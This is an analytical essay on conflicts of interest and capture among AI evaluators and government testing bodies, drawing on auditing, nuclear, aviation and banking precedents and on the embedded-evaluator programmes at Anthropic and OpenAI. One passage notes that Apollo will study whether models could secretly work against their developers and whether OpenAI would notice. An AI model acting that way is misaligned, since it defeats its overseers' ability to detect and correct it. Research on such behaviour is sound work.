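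Comparing verdicts in this way would be harder for AI, because two agencies often rate the same bond, while an unreleased AI model may have only one outside evaluator for a given danger. As a partial remedy, American law requires that when an analyst joins a company she rated, the rating agency review her work on that company from the previous year and correct the rating if a conflict of interest influenced it. An evaluator could do the same whenever one of its staff left for a developer.

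Companies also choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts. The best test of that arrangement comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on 473 industrial plants, run with the state regulator. Some plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated a random sample of the readings, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

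Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit. The plants also cut their emissions, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't separate the effect of central payment from that of the repeat readings. It's still the strongest evidence that an auditor's honesty depends on the terms of the job, because plants were assigned to the new terms at random. Repeating an AI evaluation inside a developer takes weeks and needs the developer's permission, whereas a technician can repeat a pollution reading in an afternoon.

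When auditors leave to work for a client, the colleagues who take over the audit may trust their former coworkers too much. Waste Management overstated its profits by about $1.7 billion between 1992 and 1997, while Arthur Andersen audited its accounts. Until 1997, every chief financial officer and chief accounting officer since the company went public had come from Andersen.

Researchers disagree on how typical this was. *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals* (Menon and Williams, 2004) found that companies with a former partner of their audit firm as an officer or director made larger accounting adjustments that their business didn't explain, which can be a sign of manipulated profits. But *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Quality* (Geiger, North and O'Connell, 2005) found no such pattern when companies hired financial executives from their own auditors. Even if the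 average effect is small, a few cases like Waste Management can do great damage.

Since 2002, American law has barred an audit firm from auditing a company whose chief executive, finance chief or head of accounting worked on the company's audit for that firm within the previous year. An auditor may still take such a job, but the audit firm then has to give up the client, so it has a reason to watch where its staff go. A similar cooling-off period would be hard on both AI developers and evaluators, because there are few evaluators to replace one that has to stand down.

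Movement between audit firms and their regulator has also led to leaks of confidential information. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects audits in the United States. In 2015 the audit firm KPMG hired a member of the board's staff, who brought confidential plans showing which audits the board would inspect. KPMG obtained plans for later years through another recruit from the board and a board employee who wanted a job at the firm. KPMG staff then went back over the listed audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and over cheating in staff exams. An AI evaluator's secret tests could reach a developer in the same way.

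### Examiners who work inside the firm

Some regulators place their examiners inside the companies they oversee. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done so at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s, and a site normally has at least two resident inspectors. NRC rules require the operator to give them an office and the same immediate access to the plant as regular employees. Plant staff may not warn their colleagues that an inspector has arrived. The NRC limits inspectors to seven years at one site to keep them from growing too close to the people they inspect.

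The nuclear industry pays for most of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's work through fees, but a plant operator can't choose its inspectors, dismiss them or refuse to pay after a bad report. This is the main difference between the commission's position and that of an evaluator paid under contract by an AI developer.

Resident inspectors can still miss serious faults. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the lid of the reactor vessel, although inspectors had been at the plant throughout. The NRC had also allowed the owner to postpone a shutdown for inspection, and the NRC's inspector general concluded that it did so largely to limit the owner's costs. The agency's senior staff made that decision, so rotating inspectors to keep them from growing friendly with the operator would not have prevented it.

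The Federal Reserve Bank of New York also had examiners inside the large banks before the 2008 crisis. Afterwards its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why the examiners had failed to foresee it. Beim's 2009 review described a culture in which examiners feared speaking up, weakened their findings to reach agreement, and deferred to the banks. One employee said he had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Beim relied on staff interviews, which can't show how often deference changed a decision, but employees had little to gain from describing their own institution this way.

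The dispute continued after the review. In 2012, the New York Fed fired Carmen Segarra, an examiner it had assigned to Goldman Sachs, after seven months in the job. She said her superiors had pressed her to change her finding that Goldman lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied that this was why it fired her, and a court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds. Companies could not dismiss the Fed's examiners or the NRC's inspectors, but that protection is much weaker if an examiner's own superiors don't want to hear bad news.

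Boeing's arrangement with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had fewer safeguards. The FAA has long allowed manufacturers' engineers to check designs on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these engineers at Boeing, and they reported directly to it, but from 2009 Boeing chose and managed them. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, a House of Representatives committee investigated and obtained a survey that Boeing had carried out in 2016. Of the engineers who answered, 39 per cent saw possible undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

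The crashes involved software that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilot's command. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when this happened, and judged the result catastrophic. The House committee found that some of the Boeing engineers acting for the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. These engineers had better access to Boeing than any inspector could have, but they depended on the company for their salaries and promotions. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each of these engineers and made it illegal for managers to interfere with their work.

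The nuclear inspectors had a legal right of access and worked for a public body that could shut the plant down. Boeing's engineers had access only as employees of the company they were checking. The New York Fed's examiners had legal powers and an outside employer, but not enough support from their superiors. These cases are too few to show how much each feature contributed, and the value of rotation is the least certain. An inspector who moves every few years has less time to make friends at a plant, but also to learn where its problems are.

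### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". The promise closely resembles the NRC's access rule, but no law or regulator enforces it.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Accenture, a consultancy whose AI business, Faculty, is leading the evaluation. Anthropic is paying for the work, though it says funding should eventually come from governments or a common pool. Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. In an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, evaluators argue that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update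 on independent evaluators* (October 2026) also listed independence as a requirement and said that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. Accenture has more business at stake than a nonprofit would, but it is so large that losing Anthropic as a client would hurt it less than it would hurt a small evaluator.

According to the same announcement, a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members use Anthropic's offices and equipment, and that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

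Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, although both had promised editorial independence. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decided their own conclusions and what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

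A METR report from November had such redactions. Anthropic had given METR internal data and interviews with researchers for a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic says this project was separate from the embedded programme, but the terms were similar. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

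Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could also help other companies speed up, which would increase the danger METR was warning about. The argument is reasonable, but outsiders can't judge it without seeing the evidence. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

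METR also used its access to disagree with the company. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said it was plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is some evidence that the arrangement does not simply produce approval, though a single public disagreement can't show what METR would do if a harsh finding threatened a launch.

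OpenAI announced its own programme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do. METR will examine the alignment of models in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and how the company monitors it. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's.

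The terms fall short of what Altman had promised. OpenAI can choose which of its staff Apollo's team may speak to, and in many cases approves the members of the assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but other critics made similar complaints. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

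That rule would matter most when an employee wanted to report something that managers had hidden. If an outsider had learned of the ten-second test at Boeing, it would probably have been from an engineer, not from a document the company chose to provide. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to let them in, but concludes that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment.

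In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Security researchers routinely give companies this time, because publishing a weakness before it is fixed helps attackers. Such a delay makes less sense when the finding is that managers ignored a warning, because a repair can't undo that. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

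Cooling-off rules may protect the company as much as the public. Both developers worry that embedded staff will take secrets to a rival, and one proposal would stop evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Yet INPO's nuclear inspectors are good at finding faults partly because they have experience of several plants. An evaluator who has seen only OpenAI may not realise that Anthropic does a check that OpenAI skips.

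Either company can end its programme, because no law requires it and the White House accord has no means of enforcement, and neither would have to dismiss anyone to do so. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, and Apollo's runs for four months, so OpenAI could decline to renew them. An evaluator can also leave and explain why, within the limits of its confidentiality agreement. The threat of this puts some pressure on a company that has publicly promised openness, but an evaluator that left would lose the access it needs to do its job.

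### Licensing the evaluators

Governments could make evaluators less dependent by licensing them and setting rules on their conflicts of interest. California began to do this in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for licensed private bodies to verify AI safety, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. According to CNBC, Anthropic supported both bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them.

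Earlier drafts of the two laws treated independence differently. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies for three years at a time and withdraw approval if a change compromised a body's independence from the AI industry. The 2025 text of AB 1405 focused more on honesty. It banned auditors from knowingly misrepresenting or hiding an important fact and gave the public a way to report misconduct. That ban would not have covered the evaluator in the earlier example, which chose milder wording to keep its access. To address that, a law would have to limit a developer's power to choose or drop its evaluator.

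A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would also use licensed verifiers. The policy nonprofit Fathom helped draft it, and OpenAI supports that part of the bill. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on large developers for revenue and start approving whatever they are shown.

The fullest case for this approach is *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Under their plan, the government would set a required level of safety and license private regulators to achieve it. Every developer would have to buy regulation from one of them. Competition would give the regulators a reason to invent better and cheaper methods, and they could pay enough to attract people who now work for developers. The government would need only enough expertise to judge the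 regulators' results.

Developers could pick the most lenient regulator, just as borrowers can shop around for the agency that offers the best rating. But under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, a regulator that failed to meet the government's targets would lose its licence and all its business. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* adds a penalty for developers. Those that signed up with a private regulator would be protected from some lawsuits, but would lose that protection if the regulator lost its licence for misconduct, so they would have a reason to avoid a lax one.

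This reply to capture works only if the government can tell a lax regulator from a strict one. It could do so by comparing results for common harms such as fraud, but not for rare disasters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict regulator's clients have a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a lax one's clients have a 1 per cent chance. After ten years, the strict regulator would have about a 95 per cent chance of a clean record, and the lax one about 90 per cent. The government would therefore have to inspect the regulators' work directly, which requires much of the expertise that the plan was supposed to let it do without.

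A licensed market could borrow from the experiment in Gujarat. A public body could assign regulators to developers at random, pay them from a fund that all developers had to contribute to, and send a second team to repeat some of their tests. Regulators would then compete for licences instead of clients, and could publish a harsh report without risking their next contract. However, developers would lose the freedom to choose the most suitable regulator, and might have to show their secrets to more outsiders.

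## Outside groups as a check, and their own ties

A government that licensed and paid evaluators would still need someone to notice if it became too friendly with the companies. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) proposes giving that job to groups outside government and industry, such as trade unions and environmental campaigns. It calls this tripartism, because it adds a third party to dealings between a regulator and a firm. The book's case for tripartism is theoretical and covers business regulation in general. In AI, some groups that might take on this role have close ties to technology companies or their investors.

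### The regulator, the firm and the third party

Ayres and Braithwaite start from an example by the political scientist John Scholz, in which a firm emits sulphur. The firm can comply in good faith or evade the rules. The regulator can cooperate by overlooking technical breaches while the firm cuts pollution in its own way, or it can enforce every rule strictly. The table gives the sulphur removed each year and the cost to the firm.

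| | Regulator cooperates | Regulator enforces strictly |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 tons; $2 million | 125 tons; $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons; $1 million | 75 tons; $3 million |

Strict enforcement removes 25 more tons whether the firm complies or evades, and evasion saves the firm $1 million whether the regulator is strict or not. So in a single encounter, each side does better by refusing to cooperate. The result is 75 tons removed at a cost of $3 million, although both sides would prefer 100 tons at $2 million.

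If the regulator and the firm meet every year, the regulator can punish evasion with a strict year and then cooperate again once the firm complies. A firm that evades for one year saves $1 million. To regain the regulator's trust, it must then comply during the strict year, which costs $4 million instead of $2 million. Ignoring interest, evasion doesn't pay if the firm thinks there is a better than even chance of another round.

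But regular meetings give the firm time to win the regulator over, or to find out whether she takes bribes. Suppose each ton of sulphur removed is worth $40,000 to the public (an invented figure). When the firm evades, strict enforcement brings the public another $1 million worth of clean air and costs the firm $2 million. A regulator who gives the firm's costs more than half the weight she gives the public's benefits will tolerate the evasion. The firm then pays only $1 million a year, and half the sulphur that cooperation would have removed stays in the air.

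The same sympathy can also do good. A regulator who cares about a firm's costs won't demand expensive extra equipment once the firm has cleaned up, so the firm has more reason to cooperate. Ayres and Braithwaite call this "efficient capture", though under Wei and colleagues' definition it isn't capture, because the public gains. It is difficult to get a regulator who listens to reasonable complaints but still punishes evasion.

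A 1986 study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies by Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky found that agencies prosecuted less if they oversaw few companies in a single industry, if the same inspectors kept visiting the same companies, and if many inspectors came from the industry. Less prosecution could reflect either healthy cooperation or capture, and Ayres and Braithwaite think the same conditions encourage both. AI has similar conditions, with a handful of developers and many testers who used to work for them. Rotating staff or narrowing their discretion would make both capture and useful cooperation harder.

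Under tripartism, an outside group gets all the information the regulator has, takes part in the regulator's negotiations with the firm, and has the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. In a factory, an elected union safety representative could accompany the inspector, read the report, and go to court if the inspector ignored a dangerous machine. The group could let the regulator and the firm cooperate in good faith and step in only when the regulator tolerated evasion.

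A firm would then have to win over the group as well as the regulator. In Scholz's example, a firm that switches from complying to evading, and gets away with it, saves $1 million a year. If winning over the regulator costs $600,000 a year (also invented), the firm gains $400,000. If winning over the group costs another $600,000, the firm would spend $1.2 million to save $1 million. Each further group raises the cost without increasing the saving. Ayres and Braithwaite add that some activists cannot be bribed, and doubt that any company would be foolish enough to try bribing the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader.

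An outside group could also do harm by suing firms that were cooperating in good faith. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that excluding groups makes them more aggressive. A group that can't tell whether a firm is complying will always want strict enforcement, because it removes 25 more tons either way. With full information, the group can sue only firms that evade the rules. The evidence is mixed. Scholz found that enforcement of workplace safety rules was less effective in American states where workers filed more complaints, though poor enforcement may have caused the complaints. Joseph Rees, who later studied the nuclear operators, found the opposite problem in a cooperative safety programme, where workers sometimes deferred to management.

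The firm might also win over the group. Ayres and Braithwaite propose making the group's position contestable, like that of a company that has few rivals but keeps its prices down because high prices would attract a new one. A group that went easy on a firm would risk losing its seat to a rival group, and its leaders would risk losing their posts to critics among their own members. Challengers need to know what the group agreed to, so the details must be available to many groups and all their members.

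*Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of the book, argues that it underrates the subtle and varied influence of interest groups. Contestability works best against a corrupt bargain that a rival can expose, and less well against a group that has gradually come to share a company's assumptions, particularly if rival groups share them too.

### What outside groups can do about AI

Tripartism requires outside groups to have information about AI companies, but they have little of it. Even METR couldn't publish most of its best evidence from inside Anthropic. Campaign groups usually have to rely on what developers and evaluators publish.

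These groups also have no guaranteed role. The White House accord doesn't reserve one for them, and Nguyen and colleagues' plan to have civil-society groups do some of the testing is not in force.

A right to sue is useful only if there is a legal duty to enforce, and the accord doesn't create one. The 2025 text of California's AB 1405 proposed a way to report an auditor's misconduct, which is weaker than a right to sue. Ayres and Braithwaite designed tripartism for enforcing existing rules, and thought writing new ones would need wider participation.

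Outside groups have a formal role in American rulemaking because an agency generally has to invite public comments on a proposed rule and consider them before issuing the final version. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied what commenters contribute. They gathered 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. After removing mass campaigns, duplicates and anything under two pages, they used language models to find the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664 comments.

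In comments of the same length, civil-society groups cited 2.32 times as many sources as businesses did. They cited more research articles, government documents, legal sources and websites, while businesses relied mostly on websites. In a hand-annotated sample, the language models used to extract citations found 81 to 90 per cent of them, and about a fifth of what the models extracted was wrong. These errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap unless they were much more common for one type of commenter.

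The result counts against the fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence, at least in public comments. But companies also work through trade associations, which cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual businesses did. Companies can also reach officials through lobbying and private meetings.

Tran and colleagues describe civil-society groups as "honest brokers", who widen the range of options that policymakers consider. Citation counts can't establish that they play this role, because a group may cite 50 papers that all support its own position, and the study didn't examine how commenters used their sources. Some groups also rely heavily on their own work. Just 38 commenters made more than half of all citations to a commenter's own organisation. Of those 38, 13 were civil-society groups and 10 were businesses.

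The study also doesn't show whether the comments changed any rule. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to make their rules easier to defend in court. Commenting lets a group put its views to the regulator, but doesn't give it the power to enforce a rule when the regulator won't.

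Outside groups may still know things that neither the regulator nor the company knows. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of a nursing home that promises to stop serving cold food. The inspector comes back once a year, but the residents eat there every day and will know whether the home has kept its promise. Similarly, people who use AI systems, or whose employers use them, could report everyday harms. They are much less likely to notice a fault that appears only in a test before release.

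### Outsiders working inside government

Some organisations also try to improve AI policy by placing people in government offices. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit funded mostly by the foundation Open Philanthropy, was paying AI fellows to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy's main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had also invested in Anthropic. Critics feared that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention to speculative catastrophes instead of present harms, and steer them towards licensing rules that might favour the leading companies.

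Open Philanthropy replied that it had not played an active role in screening, training or placing the fellows. That answers the charge that it picked people to promote its views, but a donor can also influence policy by choosing which kind of expertise to pay for. A senator can ignore a fellow's advice, though. A better test of the fellows' influence would compare offices before and after a fellow arrived with similar offices that had none, but there appears to be no such study.

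In Britain, the Tony Blair Institute (TBI), a think tank and consultancy founded by the former prime minister, has sent staff to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. One of TBI's major donors is Larry Ellison, co-founder of Oracle, which sells computing capacity to AI developers. *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* (Shone, 2026), an investigation for the news site openDemocracy, reported that a TBI employee claimed on LinkedIn to have played a key role in drafting the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan.

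The employee, Tom Westgarth, spent 11 months in the department from November 2024 while TBI paid him. The claim about his influence is his own, and openDemocracy quotes his profile as describing "delivering" the plan, which could mean carrying it out. TBI said the secondment was public knowledge because Westgarth had announced it at the time.

The investigation's main case is less clear. openDemocracy reported that TBI hired Laura Gilbert, who led the government's AI programme, and then seconded her straight back to her old job. Gilbert says the Ellison Institute of Technology, a separate body that Ellison founded, seconded her back briefly to hand over her team. OpenUK's profile, *Dr Laura Gilbert*, also names the Ellison Institute as her employer and describes her working one day a week at TBI and one at DSIT. If that is right, openDemocracy named the wrong employer, but the error matters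 little to anyone worried about Ellison's influence.

The larger concern is that a secondment can bypass limits on lobbying. DSIT (2026) records that Liam Wilkinson, its head of AI incubation, left on 31 March 2026 and joined TBI 13 days later. For a year he may not lobby the government on TBI's behalf. But a former official whose new employer seconds her back to the department doesn't need to lobby, because advising her old colleagues is part of her job.

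AI companies have sent people too. Faculty, which is now leading Accenture's evaluation of Anthropic, lent a staff member to Peter Kyle, Labour's shadow technology secretary, during the 2024 election campaign. That October, after Kyle took charge of DSIT, Faculty sent someone there for four months. Faculty has since won its two largest public contracts, worth £6 million and £4.5 million. The contracts came from the education and housing departments, so they are weak evidence that Kyle's department rewarded the company.

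Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, a British digital-rights organisation, told openDemocracy that the government was bringing in people who "know how to do Big Tech's bidding". The government said that it made "no apologies" for recruiting experts from universities and industry, and that its usual ethics rules applied to them.

Outsiders would struggle to count these postings. In a written answer on Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), a minister said DSIT's individual business units held the data on secondments. Computer Weekly reports that Andy Burnham's new government has since decided to disband the department, which may make its past secondments harder to trace.

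Fellows and secondees can see internal papers and attend meetings, as a group would under tripartism, and they can make a government better informed. But they answer to the officials they work with, so they are not an outside check and are poorly placed to accuse those officials of leniency or take them to court.

### Advocacy groups with ties to developers

Advocacy groups also hire from developers. In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit that researches and campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, appointed Devin Kim to the new post of president. According to CAIS's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026), Kim was an early employee of xAI and led work on the tools and research systems behind its Grok models. CAIS's executive director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI on safety.

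Kim knows how a developer trains its models, so companies may find him harder to mislead than a campaigner who has never worked for one. He may also regard xAI's habits as normal. The announcement doesn't say whether he still owns shares in the company. CAIS could publish the answer and, if he still owns shares, keep him out of its decisions about xAI.

CAIS also announced a new Washington institute, which it calls a "translation layer" between AI developers and the national-security agencies that use their models. That work will be difficult without developers' cooperation, so CAIS may face some of the same pressure evaluators face to avoid offending developers.

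Dean Ball holds a think-tank fellowship alongside his job at OpenAI. He published his plan for private regulators in 2025, before OpenAI hired him, so his salary there can't explain it. It's harder to know how freely he would now criticise OpenAI's position on the same subject. A think tank can help readers by mentioning the OpenAI job whenever it publishes him. If it acts as the third party in a dispute involving OpenAI, it would also need to keep him out of the matter.

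Critics of such ties suspect cultural capture, in which the groups share the developers' outlook even when nobody has offered them anything. Many people at AI companies and safety groups belong to the same professional circles and expect AI to become extremely powerful. Someone with that expectation may favour strict rules that only large companies can afford, and pay less attention to discrimination or surveillance.

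Defenders of these groups can point out that many of them press for rules that companies oppose. In 2024 CAIS's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans against catastrophic harm, and would have let the state's attorney general sue them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. A group that served the industry as a whole would be unlikely to have backed it. But Elon Musk, who founded xAI, also supported the bill, so CAIS's support doesn't show that it would press for a rule xAI opposed.

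Groups can also watch one another, as the Open Rights Group has done with TBI. Ayres and Braithwaite's calculation assumes that a firm has to win over each group separately. If five groups all relied on one donor who owned shares in the firm, the firm might need to persuade only that donor, and capturing all five groups would be hardly any harder than capturing one.

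## Staff from AI companies in the American and British testing bodies

A government testing body does not need donations or fees from developers, so it avoids some of the pressures on evaluators and advocacy groups. But it still has to hire people who understand how developers build and test their models, and many of those people have worked for a developer. The United States and Britain each set up such a body in late 2023, and both recruited from developers. By the end of 2026 the British institute was still publishing critical findings about American models, while the American centre had no permanent head and had reportedly been told to stop publishing its reviews.

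### The first American leadership

The US AI Safety Institute grew out of an agreement between the Biden administration and the leading developers. In 2023 the companies promised to let the government test new models before release, mainly for dangers such as cyberattacks and help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The institute was to design and run the tests. Congress never authorised or funded it, so the Commerce Department paid for it from its own budget, using what Reich (2025) calls "couch change" in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*.

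Rob Reich, a political philosopher, was a senior adviser at the US AI Safety Institute from April 2024 to January 2025. Stanford University lent him to the government at no charge during his sabbatical. American law lets outside organisations, often universities or foundations, pay for people to work as full government employees. A small body can get expert help cheaply this way, but the help is temporary. Reich left partly because he wanted to finish other projects before returning to Stanford, and partly because he didn't know what the next administration would do with the institute.

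He joined on the same day as Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety. Christiano had run OpenAI's language model alignment team and then founded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit from which METR later split off. FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership* lists seven leaders and mentions a past job at an AI developer only for Christiano. The others came from government and universities. The director, Elizabeth Kelly, had worked in the White House.

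Christiano, who had come from a developer, was still there in July 2026. Kelly, who had come from the White House, left in early 2025 and later joined Anthropic. A rule against hiring from developers would therefore have excluded Christiano but not Kelly. Two leaders' careers prove little, though, and Kelly's move doesn't show that the prospect of a job affected any test.

In March 2025 Reich said that the vast majority of the staff hired under Biden still worked at the American testing body, and that no company had withdrawn from the testing arrangement. He thought the companies had agreed to it readily because they could say that they weren't judging their own models, and because an official test might limit their liability if a model later caused a disaster. The staff therefore worried that people would mistake a narrow test for a certificate of safety.

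Reich also wanted the institute to speed up the development of professional standards in AI, which he considered less mature than those in law or biomedical research. For example, each company had its own definition of red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its faults. Self-policing requires a stated standard, and a common, repeatable test would have supplied one.

### New names and a new mission

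In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that others had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". Britain had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that February. As far as Reich could tell, the British change was mostly branding.

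The American change went further. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main government contact for testing. The centre had taken the name in that title by November 2026, after Trump told the government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The centre must assess security risks and rival countries' models, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

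A body with that mission has to promote the companies it tests, regardless of who works there. The administration announced this as its policy, so it counts as capture only if the industry sought the change and the change harmed the public.

### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre, but he was out within days. According to the department's account in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), it selected Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

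According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, the Washington Post reported that Burns had to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House intervened four days into his tenure, which people attributed partly to its hostility towards Anthropic.

The two versions differ on whether Burns had taken up the post and on who made the decision. The department gave no reason for the decision, so the versions don't conflict on that point. The press version explains the timing better, because if the department had simply preferred Fall, it could have chosen him first. It also fits with Trump's order about two months earlier that federal agencies stop using Anthropic's technology.

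Officials had a legitimate reason to hesitate over Burns. He would have come straight from Anthropic to oversee tests of its models, and recusing himself would have kept him out of an important part of the centre's work, as happened to Mary Jo White at the SEC. But the same concern would apply to someone from OpenAI or xAI. Burns had also worked at OpenAI, yet the press accounts name only Anthropic as the problem, and Christiano kept his job. A conflict-of-interest rule would have covered any shares Burns still held and the decisions he should avoid, and officials could have settled both before offering him the post.

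If the Post's account is right, the removal was political control. The White House in effect applied a rule against one former employer because of a political quarrel. Capture would require a company to have asked for the removal, and there is no public evidence that any of Anthropic's rivals did.

A removal like this may also affect the people who remain. In the earlier example, when employers valued skill highly, strictness was worth $26,000 to the official and leniency $20,000. If a strict finding about a company the president likes now brings a 10 per cent chance of losing a post she values at $100,000, strictness is worth only $16,000 and she chooses leniency. If the president dislikes the company, the same fear encourages her to be harsh. A politically controlled body would therefore treat developers according to their standing with the government, whereas a body captured by the whole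 industry would be gentle with all of them.

### Fall's resignation and the end of most public reports

Fall's background in government science gave him little influence over the administration's largest decision about AI models that summer. In June the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Fall was reportedly briefed on what the technology could do, and his staff seem to have run tests a few days before Anthropic took the models offline.

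Yet Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among people close to the president, including David Sacks, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Some of them had ties to industry, so companies may have influenced the decision without influencing the testers.

According to Mitchell, Anthropic said at the time that researchers from the centre had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government had restricted the models even though its own testers thought well of their safeguards. But this account came from Anthropic, which had the most to gain from it. Reich's colleagues had worried about this use of a narrow test.

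On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed that Fall was resigning, three months after his appointment. An official told Axios that the job had always been temporary, but the department's April statement had called Fall the "next Director", and the part Mitchell quoted set no time limit. In an August letter to Lutnick, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, asked why the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall, though elsewhere in the letter he writes that Fall resigned (Khanna, 2026). There is little evidence that anyone forced Fall out. The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but in November the centre still had only an acting director, Arvind Raman, who also runs NIST.

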